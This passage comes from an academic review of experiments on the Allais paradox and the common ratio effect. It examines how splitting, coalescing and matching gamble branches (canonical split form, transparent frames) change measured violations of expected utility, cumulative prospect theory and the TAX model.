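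The violations might also come from comparing gambles side by side, for instance if people match up similar branches and ignore them. Asking for prices can test this, because a person pricing one gamble has no other gamble to match it with. Birnbaum and Beeghley (1997), in *Violations of Branch Independence in Judgments of the Value of Gambles*, asked people for the highest price a buyer should pay and the lowest a seller should accept for each of 168 gambles. Both sets of prices violated branch independence in the direction opposite to CPT's prediction. Birnbaum and Yeary also asked for prices for the eight gambles in the dominance test, and on average people priced the dominated gamble higher in all four pairs.

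A later objection concerned the gambles themselves. Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, who proposed that people choose by comparing one feature at a time, starting with the worst prizes, argued in 2008 that the choices in Birnbaum and Navarrete's booklet had peculiarities that could set off other rules of thumb. Many had a shared branch, many had two branches of equal probability, and some of the gambles differed in expected value. A shared branch is unavoidable in a test of branch independence, so answering the objection took a different kind of test. Birnbaum (2008), in *New tests of cumulative prospect theory and the priority heuristic*, used pairs of choices like this one:

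First choice: ($66, .8; $8, .1; $7, .1) or ($92, .6; $90, .1; $7, .3)

Second choice: ($66, .7; $63, .1; $7, .2) or ($92, .7; $8, .2; $7, .1)

From the first choice to the second, the safe gamble on the left gets worse and the risky gamble on the right gets better, in each case by dominance. Anyone whose choices satisfy dominance and transitivity and who takes the risky gamble the first time must therefore take it the second time. The risky gamble's expected value rises from $66.30 to $66.70, while the safe gamble's falls from $54.30 to $53.90. TAX predicts a shift towards the safe gamble, because the risky gamble loses one of its two good branches and gains a second poor one. The 167 participants answered each choice twice, and took the risky gamble in 81% of answers to the first choice and 39% of answers to the second. Birnbaum also included a control pair, built by the same kind of splitting,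 for which TAX and its rivals all predict a shift towards the risky gamble. In that pair, the risky gamble's share of answers rose from 26% to 89%.

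## Rewriting two gambles so that their branches match

An experimenter who suspects that the description is driving a choice can rewrite both gambles so that their branches correspond one to one. Birnbaum and Schmidt (2010), in *Allais Paradoxes Can be Reversed by Presenting Choices in Canonical Split Form*, define the result of this rewriting. In the canonical split form of a choice, branches of the same rank have equal probabilities in the two gambles, and there are as few branches as possible. Getting there takes three steps:

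1. List each gamble's consequences from best to worst.
2. Add up the probabilities from the top, and mark every running total at which either gamble moves on to a different consequence.
3. Cut both gambles at all the marks, including those that came from the other gamble.

Gamble I from the dominance test, ($96, .90; $14, .05; $12, .05), changes consequence at cumulative probabilities of .90 and .95. Gamble J, ($96, .85; $90, .05; $12, .10), changes at .85 and .90. Splitting both gambles at all three points, .85, .90 and .95, gives each of them four branches.

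| Probability | .85 | .05 | .05 | .05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | $96 | $96 | $14 | $12 |
| J | $96 | $90 | $12 | $12 |

Gamble I now pays as much as J in two columns and more in the other two, so a reader can see that I dominates J without having to add any probabilities. For any pair of gambles, one dominates the other exactly when it is at least as good in every column of the canonical split form and better in at least one.

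No description with fewer branches would match the branches by rank. Each branch has only one consequence, so each gamble needs a cut at each of its own marks. The other gamble needs the same cuts for the branch probabilities to be equal. Two gambles with m and n different consequences therefore need at most m + n − 1 branches each. Gambles I and J need four each rather than five because they share the mark at .90.

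The same steps apply to Allais's two choices. The marks fall at .10 and .11 in the first choice and at .10 and .99 in the second, where the certain $1 million adds no marks.

| First choice | .10 | .01 | .89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer gamble | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| Riskier gamble | $2 million | $0 | $0 |

| Second choice | .10 | .89 | .01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer gamble | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
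| Riskier gamble | $2 million | $1 million | $0 |

The shared .89 branch now has its own column, so anyone who switches between these matched choices violates restricted branch independence, and coalescing is not involved.

The usual form of the Allais paradox involves coalescing, and Birnbaum and Schmidt trace its role in a version with smaller prizes. The first choice is between ($40, .2; $2, .8) and ($98, .1; $2, .9), and the second is between ($98, .8; $40, .2) and ($98, .9; $2, .1). To derive the second preference from the first, one splits the safer gamble's $40 branch and the riskier gamble's $2 branch, changes the shared .8 branch from $2 to $98, and then combines the safer gamble's two $40 branches and the riskier gamble's two $98 branches. The two splits and two combinations are all uses of coalescing. According to TAX, all four help the safer gamble relative to the riskier one,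 so a person who satisfied branch independence perfectly could still show the paradox.

With Allais's numbers, splitting matters only in the first choice. Dividing a certain $1 million into three branches leaves its TAX value unchanged, because a weighted average of equal prizes is that prize. The riskier gamble in the second choice already has three branches.

### Minimal and transparent frames

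People called some descriptions clearer than others long before anyone explained what made them clearer. Savage at first showed the Allais pattern. He then wrote both choices as a table of 100 numbered tickets, changed one of his answers, and felt that he had "corrected an error". Tversky and Kahneman later described dominance as "transparent" in some displays and masked in others. Hogarth and Reder objected that Tversky and Kahneman had not specified when a choice counts as transparent.

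In *Minimal Frames and Transparent Frames for Risk, Time, and Uncertainty*, Leland, Schneider and Wilcox (2019) define a frame as a table with one row for each gamble and the same number of columns in both rows. Each column gives a consequence and a probability for each gamble.

In a minimal frame, no consequence appears twice in the same row. The frame is also monotone if the consequences run from best to worst. Two gambles with equal numbers of different consequences have exactly one monotone minimal frame, apart from swapping the rows. If the numbers are unequal, the shorter row must repeat a consequence to fill the table, and the uniqueness result no longer applies. For a sure amount, Leland and colleagues by convention repeat the amount opposite each prize of the other gamble, with the same probability as that prize.

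A transparent frame has five properties. Any prize and probability that the gambles have in common are shown separately from the rest. The remaining consequences are listed in order of value, so that the best one in each gamble is in the same column. The two probabilities in each column are equal. The probabilities in each row add to 1, and no column has a probability of zero.

To construct the frame, take each prize that occurs in both gambles and set aside the smaller of its two probabilities. Put what remains of each gamble in order, and form a column by pairing the first remaining prize in one with the first in the other. The column's probability is the smaller of their unused probabilities. This uses up at least one of the two prizes, and the next column starts from what is left. For any two gambles with finitely many consequences, the procedure produces exactly one frame, again apart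 from swapping rows.

For gambles I and J, the procedure sets aside .85 of $96 and .05 of $12, then pairs $96 with $90 and $14 with $12. These are the four columns of the canonical split form in a different order. According to Leland and colleagues, the transparent frame differs from the canonical split form by separating common consequences. This can change which prizes are paired as well as the order of the columns. One choice in Birnbaum and McIntosh's series is between gambles with equally likely prizes, ($54, $50, $33) and ($96, $33, $12). It is already in canonical split form, which matches branches by rank, so $50 faces $33 and $33 faces $12. This hides the fact that the gambles share a prize. A transparent frame pairs $33 with $33, leaving $50 opposite $12.

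The predictions for the two frames come from a model that Leland and Schneider call salience weighted utility over presentations. Write xᵢ and pᵢ for the consequence and probability in column i of the first gamble, and yᵢ and qᵢ for those of the second. A person chooses the first gamble if

Σ [φ(pᵢ, qᵢ)(pᵢ − qᵢ)(u(xᵢ) + u(yᵢ))/2 + μ(xᵢ, yᵢ)(u(xᵢ) − u(yᵢ))(pᵢ + qᵢ)/2] > 0.

The functions φ and μ give extra weight to differences in probability and in prize that stand out. If both always equal 1, the sum reduces to the difference in expected utility. In a transparent frame, pᵢ equals qᵢ in every column, so the first term vanishes, and a column with identical prizes adds nothing to the sum. The model therefore satisfies dominance and shows no Allais effect in transparent frames, whatever the shapes of φ and μ, as long as u is increasing. In minimal frames, it can violate dominance and show an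 Allais effect. CPT predicts the same choices in both frames.

### An experiment with 100 pairs

Leland and colleagues tested these predictions on 137 undergraduates in 2016. Each student made 100 choices, one at a time on a computer screen, and then played one of the chosen gambles, picked at random, for prizes of up to $60. The student drew a raffle ticket from a red bag for one gamble in a pair or a blue bag for the other, so the two gambles were statistically independent. Forty pairs tested the predictions, and the researchers used most of the other 60 to estimate the models' parameters.

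Six of the test pairs concerned dominance. The students chose the dominated gamble 67%, 81% and 57% of the time in minimal frames, and 3%, 2% and 3% of the time in transparent frames of the same gambles.

The supplement to the paper, in which Leland and colleagues list every pair, complicates the comparison. The first "minimal" display was

($30, .90; $25, .07; $0, .01; $0, .02) or ($30, .90; $25, .06; $20, .01; $0, .03).

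The gamble on the left dominates. It has only three different consequences, so the display splits its chance of $0 into two branches to fill the fourth column. With its prior parameters, TAX values the left gamble at $15.24 and the right one at $19.09. Combining the two $0 branches raises the value of the left gamble to $19.36, and TAX then predicts that people will choose it. The same holds for the other two dominance pairs. So a minimal frame is not always the coalesced form, and under TAX, the violations in these pairs result from splitting one branch.

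Another 18 test pairs concerned the common ratio effect, a second pattern that Allais described. People who prefer a sure $30 to a .8 chance of $40 often switch to the riskier gamble when both chances shrink by the same factor, which violates expected utility theory. The table shows the percentage of students who chose the riskier gamble in one of the two groups of pairs.

| Choice | Minimal frame | Transparent frame |
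|---|---|---|
| $40 with .60, or $30 with .75 | 21% | 5% |
| $40 with .40, or $30 with .50 | 32% | 7% |
| $40 with .20, or $30 with .25 | 45% | 12% |
| $40 with .04, or $30 with .05 | 69% | 32% |

Only 7% took the risk when the $30 was certain. The other group, which started from a sure $25 or a .75 chance of $40, gave similar results. In the transparent frame, the majority choice no longer reversed, but part of the effect remained, since risky choices still rose significantly at the smallest probabilities. Leland and colleagues attribute this to weaker preferences, which make choices less consistent when little is at stake.

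The 16 Allais pairs produced the clearest failure. The first choice in each group was between $25 for sure and a gamble on $40, $25 or $0. For the second choice, the experimenters changed the shared $25 branch to $0 in both gambles. The table again shows the percentage who chose the riskier gamble.

| Probabilities of $40, shared prize, $0 | Shared $25, minimal | Shared $25, transparent | Shared $0, minimal | Shared $0, transparent |
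|---|---|---|---|---|
| .40, .50, .10 | 43% | 41% | 61% | 22% |
| .20, .75, .05 | 50% | 41% | 77% | 34% |
| .50, .40, .10 | 44% | 46% | 61% | 26% |
| .25, .70, .05 | 51% | 50% | 75% | 34% |

When the shared prize was $25, the two frames differed only in column order, because the convention for sure amounts already matches the branches. Choices differed little between the frames, as predicted. When the shared prize was $0, risky choices were much rarer in transparent frames than in minimal ones. In minimal frames, all four groups showed the usual Allais effect, taking more risk when the shared prize fell from $25 to $0. In transparent frames, the salience model predicts no change, but risk taking fell significantly in three of the four groups. Leland and colleagues know of no theory that predicts this reversed effect.

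TAX with its prior parameters does not predict it either. In the first row of the table, the safer gamble is better on the .10 branch and worse on the .40 branch. The ratio of the first branch's weight to the second's is 1.84 when the shared prize is $25 and 1.07 when it is $0, so under TAX the safer gamble should be less attractive when the shared prize is $0. With linear utility, any ratio above .6 favors the safer gamble, and TAX does correctly predict that it will be more popular in all eight transparent frames.

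Unequal error rates could also have contributed, and the data provide no direct check on this because each student saw each pair only once.

Choices agreed with expected utility more often in transparent frames in all 12 comparisons, and the difference was significant at the 10% level in nine. Risky choices were on average 31 percentage points less common in those frames. Leland and colleagues also fitted the salience model and rank-dependent utility to each student's choices in the other frames, then used the fitted models to predict choices in transparent ones. The salience model predicted better for 125 of the 137 students. Rank-dependent utility was bound to predict poorly here because it treats all frames alike, and the comparison did not include TAX.

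### What matching removes from each test

Matched branches simplify the choice for the participant, but they also change which axioms the choice tests. The test of restricted branch independence is unaffected. The gambles S and R introduced earlier, like S′ and R′, each have branches with probabilities of .8, .1 and .1 in the same order of rank. The three-step procedure therefore leaves all four unchanged, and TAX and CPT still predict opposite violations.

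Once the branches match, a test of dominance no longer distinguishes between the models. When corresponding branches have equal probabilities and ranks, TAX gives them equal weights in both gambles, so it never assigns a lower value to a gamble that is at least as good in every branch. Birnbaum reports TAX values of $53.1 and $51.4 for the matched versions of I and J, compared with $45.8 and $63.1 for the original versions. Expected utility, CPT and original prospect theory also predict that people will choose I in matched form. An experiment that used only this form would therefore test whether people prefer more money to less.

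Cumulative independence loses the assumption in dispute. In the lower condition, a preference for S over R requires a preference for S″ over R″, which are

S″ = ($10, .8; $44, .2) and R″ = ($10, .9; $98, .1).

Matching their branches gives

($10, .8; $44, .1; $44, .1) and ($10, .8; $10, .1; $98, .1).

These gambles appear in the derivation of the condition just before the last step, coalescing. With their branches left uncombined, the test depends only on comonotonic branch independence, monotonicity and transitivity. The upper condition changes in the same way. S‴ becomes ($40, .1; $40, .1; $98, .8) and R‴ becomes ($10, .1; $98, .1; $98, .8). The table shows how this affects the TAX values.

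| Choice | Coalesced | Matched |
|---|---|---|
| S″ or R″ | $16.23 or $20.37 | $18.11 or $17.00 |
| S‴ or R‴ | $68.04 or $58.29 | $59.77 or $65.50 |

TAX predicts a preference for S over R and for R′ over S′, so the two conditions imply preferences for S″ and R‴. TAX predicts these preferences in matched form but the opposite ones in coalesced form. The matched-form result does not depend on the prior parameters, because TAX always satisfies the three remaining assumptions. CPT satisfies both conditions in either form, so neither model predicts a violation in matched form.

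| Test | Axioms tested in matched form | Models that can still violate them |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted branch independence | The same axiom | CPT, TAX |
| Allais choices | Restricted branch independence | CPT, TAX |
| Stochastic dominance | Monotonicity | None |
| Cumulative independence | Comonotonic branch independence, monotonicity, transitivity | None |

*The last column covers expected utility, original prospect theory, CPT and TAX, without editing rules.*

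This limits what a critic can mean by calling a violation of cumulative independence a mere framing effect. Matching the branches is the obvious way to remove such an effect from the test, but it also removes coalescing. If the violations then disappeared, that would confirm TAX's prediction and contradict CPT's. Supposing that people forgot to combine the equal branches before judging the gambles would not help CPT either, because its formula gives the same value whether or not the branches are combined.

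The matched form is still useful as a comparison. If violations of cumulative independence persisted in that form, one of the other three assumptions would have to be false. An experiment that presents both forms to the same people can therefore show whether the violations come from coalescing or from another assumption, but the matched form alone cannot show that coalescing fails.

### Whether any description is neutral

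A test of expected utility cannot assume that transparent frames reveal what people really prefer and that other frames distort it, because the theory helped to define which frames count as transparent. Leland and colleagues say that an account of transparency needs a normative basis and that theirs is expected utility. They grant that a supporter of another theory might want a different definition, for example one that shows how the two gambles' outcomes are correlated. Setting the common consequences apart suggests to the reader that they are irrelevant, which branch independence asserts and Allais denied.

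The layout of the canonical split form makes no such suggestion, but the form is only partly neutral because it equalizes the number of branches and their probabilities, not how many of them are good. In Allais's first choice, matching gives the safer gamble a second winning branch and the riskier gamble a second losing one. This favors the safer gamble for someone who reacts to the number of good and bad branches.

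The requirement to use as few branches as possible is also just for economy and has no basis in psychological theory. If every matched branch were cut in half, the gambles would still match. Under TAX, an even chance of $98 or $2 is worth $34.00 when it has two branches but $30.80 when it has four branches of .25, so two matched descriptions of the same choice need not be equivalent. Birnbaum and Schmidt found that splitting branches evenly in this way changed choices very little, which counts against the prior version of TAX and suggests that how finely the branches are split may not matter much.

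Matching may also give people a new way to choose. With unequal probabilities, they have to weigh a better prize against a worse chance. Once the probabilities agree, they can compare the prizes column by column and cancel any column with equal prizes. Their choices may then satisfy branch independence only because the display made cancelling easy. The same people might evaluate each gamble as a whole if the two appeared separately or in coalesced form.

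This possible bias runs in one direction, because cancelling shared branches can hide a violation of branch independence but cannot create one. A systematic violation in matched form is therefore strong evidence against the axiom, since this is the form in which the axiom is easiest to follow. Agreement with the axiom is weaker evidence for it, because the agreement could reflect either a stable preference or a habit of cancelling that the display encouraged.

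## What matching branches does to the measured violations

The first experiments to isolate splitting studied the regret effects mentioned earlier, in which choices seem to depend on which prizes line up. Starmer and Sugden (1993), in *Testing for juxtaposition and event splitting effects*, noticed that experiments showing such effects had not controlled for the number of separate events in which a prize appeared. They tested alignment and splitting independently and concluded that splitting was largely responsible. Humphrey (1995), in *Regret Aversion or Event-Splitting Effects?*, confirmed this under both complete and incomplete information. Alignment may still have some effect of its own, since Bruhin, Manai and Santos-Pinto (2021), in *Risk and Rationality*, varied how the payoffs of Allais gambles lined up and found that choices depended on this as well as on probability weighting.

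In another paper, Humphrey also lists splitting as a possible explanation for some apparent failures of transitivity that had seemed to support regret theory. This matters because choice tests of coalescing assume transitivity.

The mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce objected that the early splitting experiments had compared different people. With random assignment, a difference between the groups shows that the description affects somebody. But coalescing is a claim about each person's preferences, and group percentages cannot show how many people violate it. If splitting moves as many people towards a gamble as away from it, the percentages stay the same and the violations go undetected. Later experimenters therefore gave both descriptions to the same people.

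### Dividing the Allais paradox into steps

The same approach can show which axiom fails in the Allais paradox. The experimenter presents each choice in coalesced form and in canonical split form, so that each step between choices tests a single axiom, assuming transitivity. The table uses the small-prize version of the paradox introduced above. Its three choices differ only in whether a shared .8 branch pays $2, $40 or $98.

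| Choice | Safer gamble | Riskier gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 1, coalesced | ($40, .2; $2, .8) | ($98, .1; $2, .9) |
| 1, split | ($40, .1; $40, .1; $2, .8) | ($98, .1; $2, .1; $2, .8) |
| 2, split | ($40, .1; $40, .8; $40, .1) | ($98, .1; $40, .8; $2, .1) |
| 2, coalesced | $40 for sure | ($98, .1; $40, .8; $2, .1) |
| 3, split | ($98, .8; $40, .1; $40, .1) | ($98, .8; $98, .1; $2, .1) |
| 3, coalesced | ($98, .8; $40, .2) | ($98, .9; $2, .1) |

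Coalescing links each split choice to its coalesced form, and restricted branch independence links the split choices to one another. Anyone who chooses differently in the first and last rows must therefore have switched at one of these steps, and their split choices show which one.

The next table gives the predictions. Those for CPT and TAX use the published parameters.

| Step | Axiom tested | Expected utility | Original prospect theory, without editing | CPT | TAX |
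|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split choice 1 | Coalescing | No change | Can change | No change | Risky to safe |
| Raise shared $2 to $40, split form | Restricted branch independence | No change | No change | Risky to safe | Safe both times |
| Raise shared $2 to $98, split form | Restricted branch independence | No change | No change | Risky to safe | Safe to risky |
| Coalesce choice 2 | Coalescing | No change | Can change | No change | No change |
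| Coalesce choice 3 | Coalescing | No change | Can change | No change | Risky to safe |

For coalesced gambles, CPT and TAX both predict the Allais pattern of choosing the risky gamble in choice 1 and the safe one in choice 3. For the split forms, CPT predicts that the paradox will be just as large, because under CPT it comes entirely from violations of branch independence. TAX predicts that it will reverse. If original prospect theory is right and people do not edit, the paradox should disappear.

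### Birnbaum's dissection and its replication

Birnbaum carried out this "dissection" in 2004 with choices that included the six above, describing each gamble as an urn of 100 colored marbles. According to his summary, people violated both coalescing and restricted branch independence, the latter in the direction opposite to the one CPT requires. He concluded that coalescing was the main cause of the paradox, but his analysis did not allow for unequal error rates.

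Birnbaum and Schmidt repeated the six choices in a design that could account for errors. They tested 104 undergraduates in one study and 107 in another, with slightly different prizes in the second. Each student made every choice twice, with about 20 minutes of other tasks between, and three students played one of their chosen gambles for up to $100. In the first study, the riskier gamble in every choice had an expected value $2 higher than the safer one. The table shows how often the students chose the riskier gamble, next to the TAX and CPT values for the first study's prizes (safer gamble first).

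| Choice | TAX | CPT | Risky choices, first study | Risky choices, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, coalesced | $8.96 or $13.32 | $10.71 or $16.89 | 59% | 66% |
| 1, split | $11.07 or $9.63 | $10.71 or $16.89 | 42% | 40% |
| 2, split | $40 or $30.58 | $40 or $38.00 | 59% | 56% |
| 2, coalesced | $40 or $30.58 | $40 or $38.00 | 57% | 63% |
| 3, split | $59.77 or $62.55 | $74.52 or $67.59 | 60% | 47% |
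| 3, coalesced | $68.04 or $54.68 | $74.52 or $67.59 | 25% | 17% |

In coalesced form, the gambles produce a large Allais effect. The share of risky choices falls between choices 1 and 3, from 59% to 25% in the first study and from 66% to 17% in the second. In split form, the share rises from 42% to 60% in the first study and from 40% to 47% in the second.

The repeated answers let Birnbaum and Schmidt estimate how many students had really changed their preference rather than made an error (see the section on response errors). In coalesced form, an estimated 48% of the first group and 65% of the second had the Allais pattern, preferring the risky gamble in choice 1 and the safe one in choice 3. Almost nobody had the opposite pattern. In split form, the estimates for the Allais pattern fell to 6% and 11%, and those for the opposite pattern rose to 25% and 17%. The reversal is therefore clear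 in the first group and slight in the second.

The direct tests of coalescing were more one-sided. When Birnbaum and Schmidt split choice 3, an estimated 47% of the first group and 28% of the second moved from the safe gamble to the risky one, and nobody moved the other way. When they split choice 1, 14% and 29% moved from the risky gamble to the safe one, and again nobody moved the other way. Both shifts were in the direction that TAX predicts.

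Splitting the certain $40 into three branches changed the overall percentages little, but in the first study about 11% of students moved towards the risky gamble and 9% moved away from it. Comparing two separate groups would have missed these opposing shifts, which supports testing both forms on the same people. Under both TAX and CPT, splitting a sure amount should have no effect, so even these small shifts are evidence against both models.

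The title of Birnbaum and Schmidt's paper promises that canonical split form can reverse Allais paradoxes, but it did not do so in every pair they tested. In a second pair of choices, a shared .4 branch changed from $40 to $98:

($40, .6; $2, .4) or ($98, .1; $40, .4; $2, .5)

($98, .4; $40, .2; $2, .4) or ($98, .5; $2, .5)

For this pair, the coalesced forms produced the largest effect in the experiment. Risky choices fell from 73% to 21% in the first study and from 74% to 24% in the second. In canonical split form, they fell from 42% to 40% and from 46% to 34%. After correcting for errors, Birnbaum and Schmidt estimated that nobody in the first study had a preference that violated branch independence, and that 7% in the second did, in the usual Allais direction. Matching the branches therefore removed nearly all of the paradox without reversing it.

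Part of the original swing may have had little to do with the shared branch, because in both coalesced choices students favored the gamble with three different prizes over the gamble with two. TAX does not predict this preference for an extra outcome. In the second choice, it wrongly predicts that students would prefer the risky gamble, with a calculated value of $34.00, to the safe one, at $30.69.

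Birnbaum and Schmidt also split the second choice another way, dividing the safe gamble's $98 branch into branches with probabilities .1 and .3 and the risky gamble's $2 branch into .3, .1 and .1, and leaving the other branches whole. Both gambles again had four branches, but the probabilities no longer matched. The proportion choosing the risky gamble dropped from 40% in canonical split form to 23% in the first study, and from 34% to 20% in the second. So the effect of splitting depends on which branches the experimenter splits.

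### Splitting the gambles without matching them

Perhaps canonical split form weakens the paradox only because it puts the shared branch in plain view, where people can cancel it. Weber (2007), in *The effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox*, tested this by splitting the gambles in a way that hid the shared branch. Her first choice was between a sure $25,000 and a gamble with a .10 chance of a larger prize, an .89 chance of $25,000 and a .01 chance of nothing. In the second choice, the shared .89 chance paid nothing. Weber presented this second choice in three forms:

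| Form | Safer gamble | Riskier gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Coalesced | .11 chance of $25,000, .89 of $0 | .10 chance of the larger prize, .90 of $0 |
| Standard split | .10 and .01 chances of $25,000, .89 of $0 | .10 chance of the larger prize, .01 and .89 of $0 |
| Nonstandard split | .05 and .06 chances of $25,000, .89 of $0 | .10 chance of the larger prize, .45 and .45 of $0 |

In the nonstandard split, no branch of one gamble has the same probability as a branch of the other, so there is nothing obvious to cancel.

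Weber also replaced single choices with a more sensitive measure. A person may become more willing to take risks when the shared $25,000 disappears, but a pair of fixed choices detects this only if the change is large enough to switch which gamble the person picks. A computer therefore raised or lowered the larger prize after each answer until it had narrowed down the amount at which each of the 174 undergraduates was indifferent. Two check choices followed, and anyone who failed them started again. Weber discarded an answer after three failed attempts, which removed 11% of the data.

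A higher prize at indifference means more risk aversion, so the Allais paradox appears as a higher prize when the shared branch pays $25,000 than when it pays nothing. The average difference was $14,866 in coalesced form, $2,498 with the standard split, and −$2,438 with the nonstandard split. Neither split difference was significantly different from zero. In both split conditions, Weber also split the sure $25,000 into three branches. The paradox therefore disappeared on average even when the split made the shared branch harder to see. Weber reports a consistent finding from Birnbaum in 2007 that splitting only the risky gamble, which does most to expose the shared branch, left the paradox in place, whereas splitting only the safe gamble removed it.

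An average of zero does not mean that people followed expected utility. The percentages of students with each pattern were:

| Form | Allais pattern | Reverse pattern | Consistent with expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalesced | 44% | 12% | 44% |
| Standard split | 30% | 22% | 49% |
| Nonstandard split | 28% | 38% | 35% |

Consistent answers rose only slightly with the standard split and fell with the nonstandard one. Much of the effect of splitting was to replace violations that were mostly in one direction with violations balanced between the two. Weber obtained each amount only once, so some of the remaining violations in both directions may be noise.

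Neither CPT nor TAX fits the amounts well. The table gives the larger prize at which each model, with its published parameters, predicts a person would be indifferent.

| Shared branch and form | Average answer | TAX | CPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000, coalesced | $49,007 | $105,200 | $38,900 |
| $25,000, split | $42,652 | $105,200 | $38,900 |
| $0, coalesced | $33,275 | $26,600 | $26,400 |
| $0, standard split | $39,950 | $45,000 | $26,400 |
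| $0, nonstandard split | $45,024 | $55,900 | $26,400 |

CPT predicts a paradox of about $12,500, close to the one Weber found in coalesced form, but it predicts the same figure after splitting. TAX puts the three forms with a shared $0 in the right order, but it greatly overestimates the appeal of the sure $25,000, so it predicts that a paradox of about $60,000 will remain after the standard split. The procedure capped the answers, and many students reached the cap when the sure amount was on offer, so the true average there may be higher than $49,007. However, many others gave the lowest possible answer, which TAX does not predict.

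Weber did not regard her results as enough to reject CPT. People may notice that the split safe gamble offers more ways to win and choose it for that reason, without evaluating the probabilities. Splitting would then override the process behind the Allais paradox and reveal little about it. (The section on why splitting changes choices takes up this explanation.)

### Eliminated, reduced or reversed

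Experiments that split Allais gambles have mostly found fewer violations of expected utility. Weber lists seven studies or pairs of studies with this result, going back to Slovic and Tversky in 1974. The one exception he lists is a 1974 experiment by Moskowitz, in which the form of presentation made no difference. Researchers disagree about the violations that remain. Weber found no paradox on average, while Birnbaum found a reversed paradox in his 2004 dissection. Birnbaum and Schmidt found a reversal in one pair and almost nothing in another. In an earlier experiment, Birnbaum, Schmidt and Schneider found only minimal or unsystematic violations in split form after allowing for errors. In the transparent frames of Leland and colleagues, described in the previous section, the paradox reversed in three of the four groups of choices.

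Some of the disagreement comes from the experiments measuring different things. Weber reports an average amount, in which opposite violations cancel out, whereas Birnbaum and Schmidt estimate the proportion of people with each pattern. The choices also differ. Weber moved the shared branch between the worst prize and a middle one, while Birnbaum and Schmidt found their clearest reversal by moving it between the worst prize and the best. These are different tests in TAX, because the first changes the weight of the riskier gamble's top prize relative to its worst prize, and the second changes it relative to a middle branch.

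CPT predicts that splitting leaves the paradox at full size, and none of these experiments found that, so it makes little difference to CPT which of these results is correct. The disagreement matters more for choosing between original prospect theory and TAX. If matching eliminates the paradox, then a failure of coalescing is enough to explain it, and prospect theory without its editing rules can fit the data. With CPT's weighting and utility functions, this version of prospect theory predicts the majority's preference in five of the six choices in the first study above, while TAX predicts it in four. But this version predicts the same preference in every split choice, so it cannot explain a reversal among them.

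### The common ratio effect

Allais's other paradox, the common ratio effect, has a similar decomposition. Schmidt and Seidl (2014), in *Reconsidering the common ratio effect*, started from a choice between a sure €3 and a .8 chance of €4. Dividing both chances by four gives a .25 chance of €3 or a .20 chance of €4, and people often switch to the riskier gamble. To derive the second choice from the first, one needs three axioms:

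1. Compound independence says that preferences should stay the same when a person has to pass a first stage, here with a .25 chance of success, before playing either gamble.
2. Reduction of compound lotteries says that a two-stage gamble is as good as the single-stage gamble with the same branches and final probabilities.
3. Coalescing says that merging the two separate chances of winning nothing makes no difference.

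Schmidt and Seidl gave each of these choices to a different group of economics students in Kiel, 162 in total. Each student made a single choice and received the winnings in cash.

| Version | Students | Chose the €4 gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Sure €3 or .8 chance of €4 | 41 | 51% |
| Two stages | 40 | 50% |
| One stage, chance of nothing split | 40 | 55% |
| One stage, coalesced | 41 | 73% |

The first three versions gave almost the same result, which then jumped at the last step, coalescing. TAX predicts a change in this direction. Under the model, the .20 chance of €4 is worth 73 cents when coalesced and 51 cents when split, compared with 63 cents for the alternative.

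The evidence for this step is thin, however. The difference between 55% and 73% is significant at the 5% level only in a one-sided test (p = .043, or .087 two-sided). With about 40 people per group, the similar percentages in the other versions do not establish that compound independence and reduction hold. Luce's objection also applies, since no student saw two versions. The split version was also not in canonical split form, because Schmidt and Seidl divided the riskier gamble's .80 chance of nothing into .05 and .75 but left the safer gamble's .25 chance of €3 whole. According to TAX, splitting that chance as well would have favored the safer gamble further.

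Two other results suggest that coalescing is only part of the explanation. Robin Cubitt and co-workers found in 1998 that 38% of people took the risk in the basic choice and 66% did so when they had to commit before the first stage. Schmidt and Seidl say they cannot explain this difference with their own result. Leland and colleagues found that part of the common ratio effect survived in transparent frames.

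### When there is a paradox to remove

An experiment can show that matching eliminates the Allais paradox only if the paradox appears when the gambles are in coalesced form, and often it does not. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko reanalyzed 83 experiments from 30 published studies (9,152 observations) in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*. They included only the classic version, in which one option is a sure amount. By a one-sided test at the 5% level, 38 experiments show the paradox, 28 show no significant imbalance between the two kinds of switch, and 17 show a reversed paradox.

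John Conlisk's 1989 experiments illustrate all three outcomes. With hypothetical prizes in the millions, 44% of participants showed the Allais pattern and 7% showed the reverse. In a pilot study with small real prizes, the figures were 4% and 6%. When Conlisk described the hypothetical millions as a gamble in several stages, 11% showed the Allais pattern and 17% showed the reverse.

Blavatskyy and colleagues estimated how the features of an experiment affect these percentages:

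- Larger prizes make the Allais pattern more common. Hypothetical prizes also seem to, by about 10 percentage points, but this estimate is not significant once one allows for similarities between experiments in the same study. Since the largest prizes were nearly always hypothetical, the two effects are hard to separate.
- Stating the probabilities directly, instead of using several stages or frequencies, makes the pattern more common by about 13 points.
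- The pattern is also more common when the middle prize is close to the top one. Kahneman and Tversky used 2,400 and 2,500 Israeli pounds, and 59% of their participants showed it.
- The reverse pattern depends on how the riskier gamble divides the probability that it takes from the sure amount. In Allais's example, .10 goes to the top prize and .01 to nothing. An equal division makes the reverse pattern about 10 points more common than this ten-to-one division. In Chris Starmer's 1992 experiment, which used an equal division, 27% showed the reverse pattern and 9% the usual one.

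The review does not record whether the experimenters split any branches, so it cannot measure the effect of matching. But splitting may partly explain its finding about multi-stage displays. Schmidt and Seidl, for instance, moved the chance of winning nothing that both gambles shared into a first stage. This separated it from the riskier gamble's other chance of winning nothing, which split a branch as well as changing the display format.

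The absence of the paradox from a pair of coalesced choices is weak evidence that people satisfy the axioms, as choices 1 and 2 in Birnbaum and Schmidt's first study show. Blavatskyy and colleagues conclude that the paradox is fragile, and their review would lead one to expect little or no paradox in this pair, which has a sure $40, small prizes that some participants could win, and an equal division of .1 and .1. Indeed, 59% of students chose the risky gamble in choice 1 and 57% in choice 2. But the percentage changed in the split forms of these choices. It fell from 59% to 42% when Birnbaum and Schmidt split choice 1, rose back to 59% when they changed the shared $2 to $40, and ended at 57% when they coalesced choice 2. The corresponding percentages in the second study were 66%, 40%, 56% and 63%.

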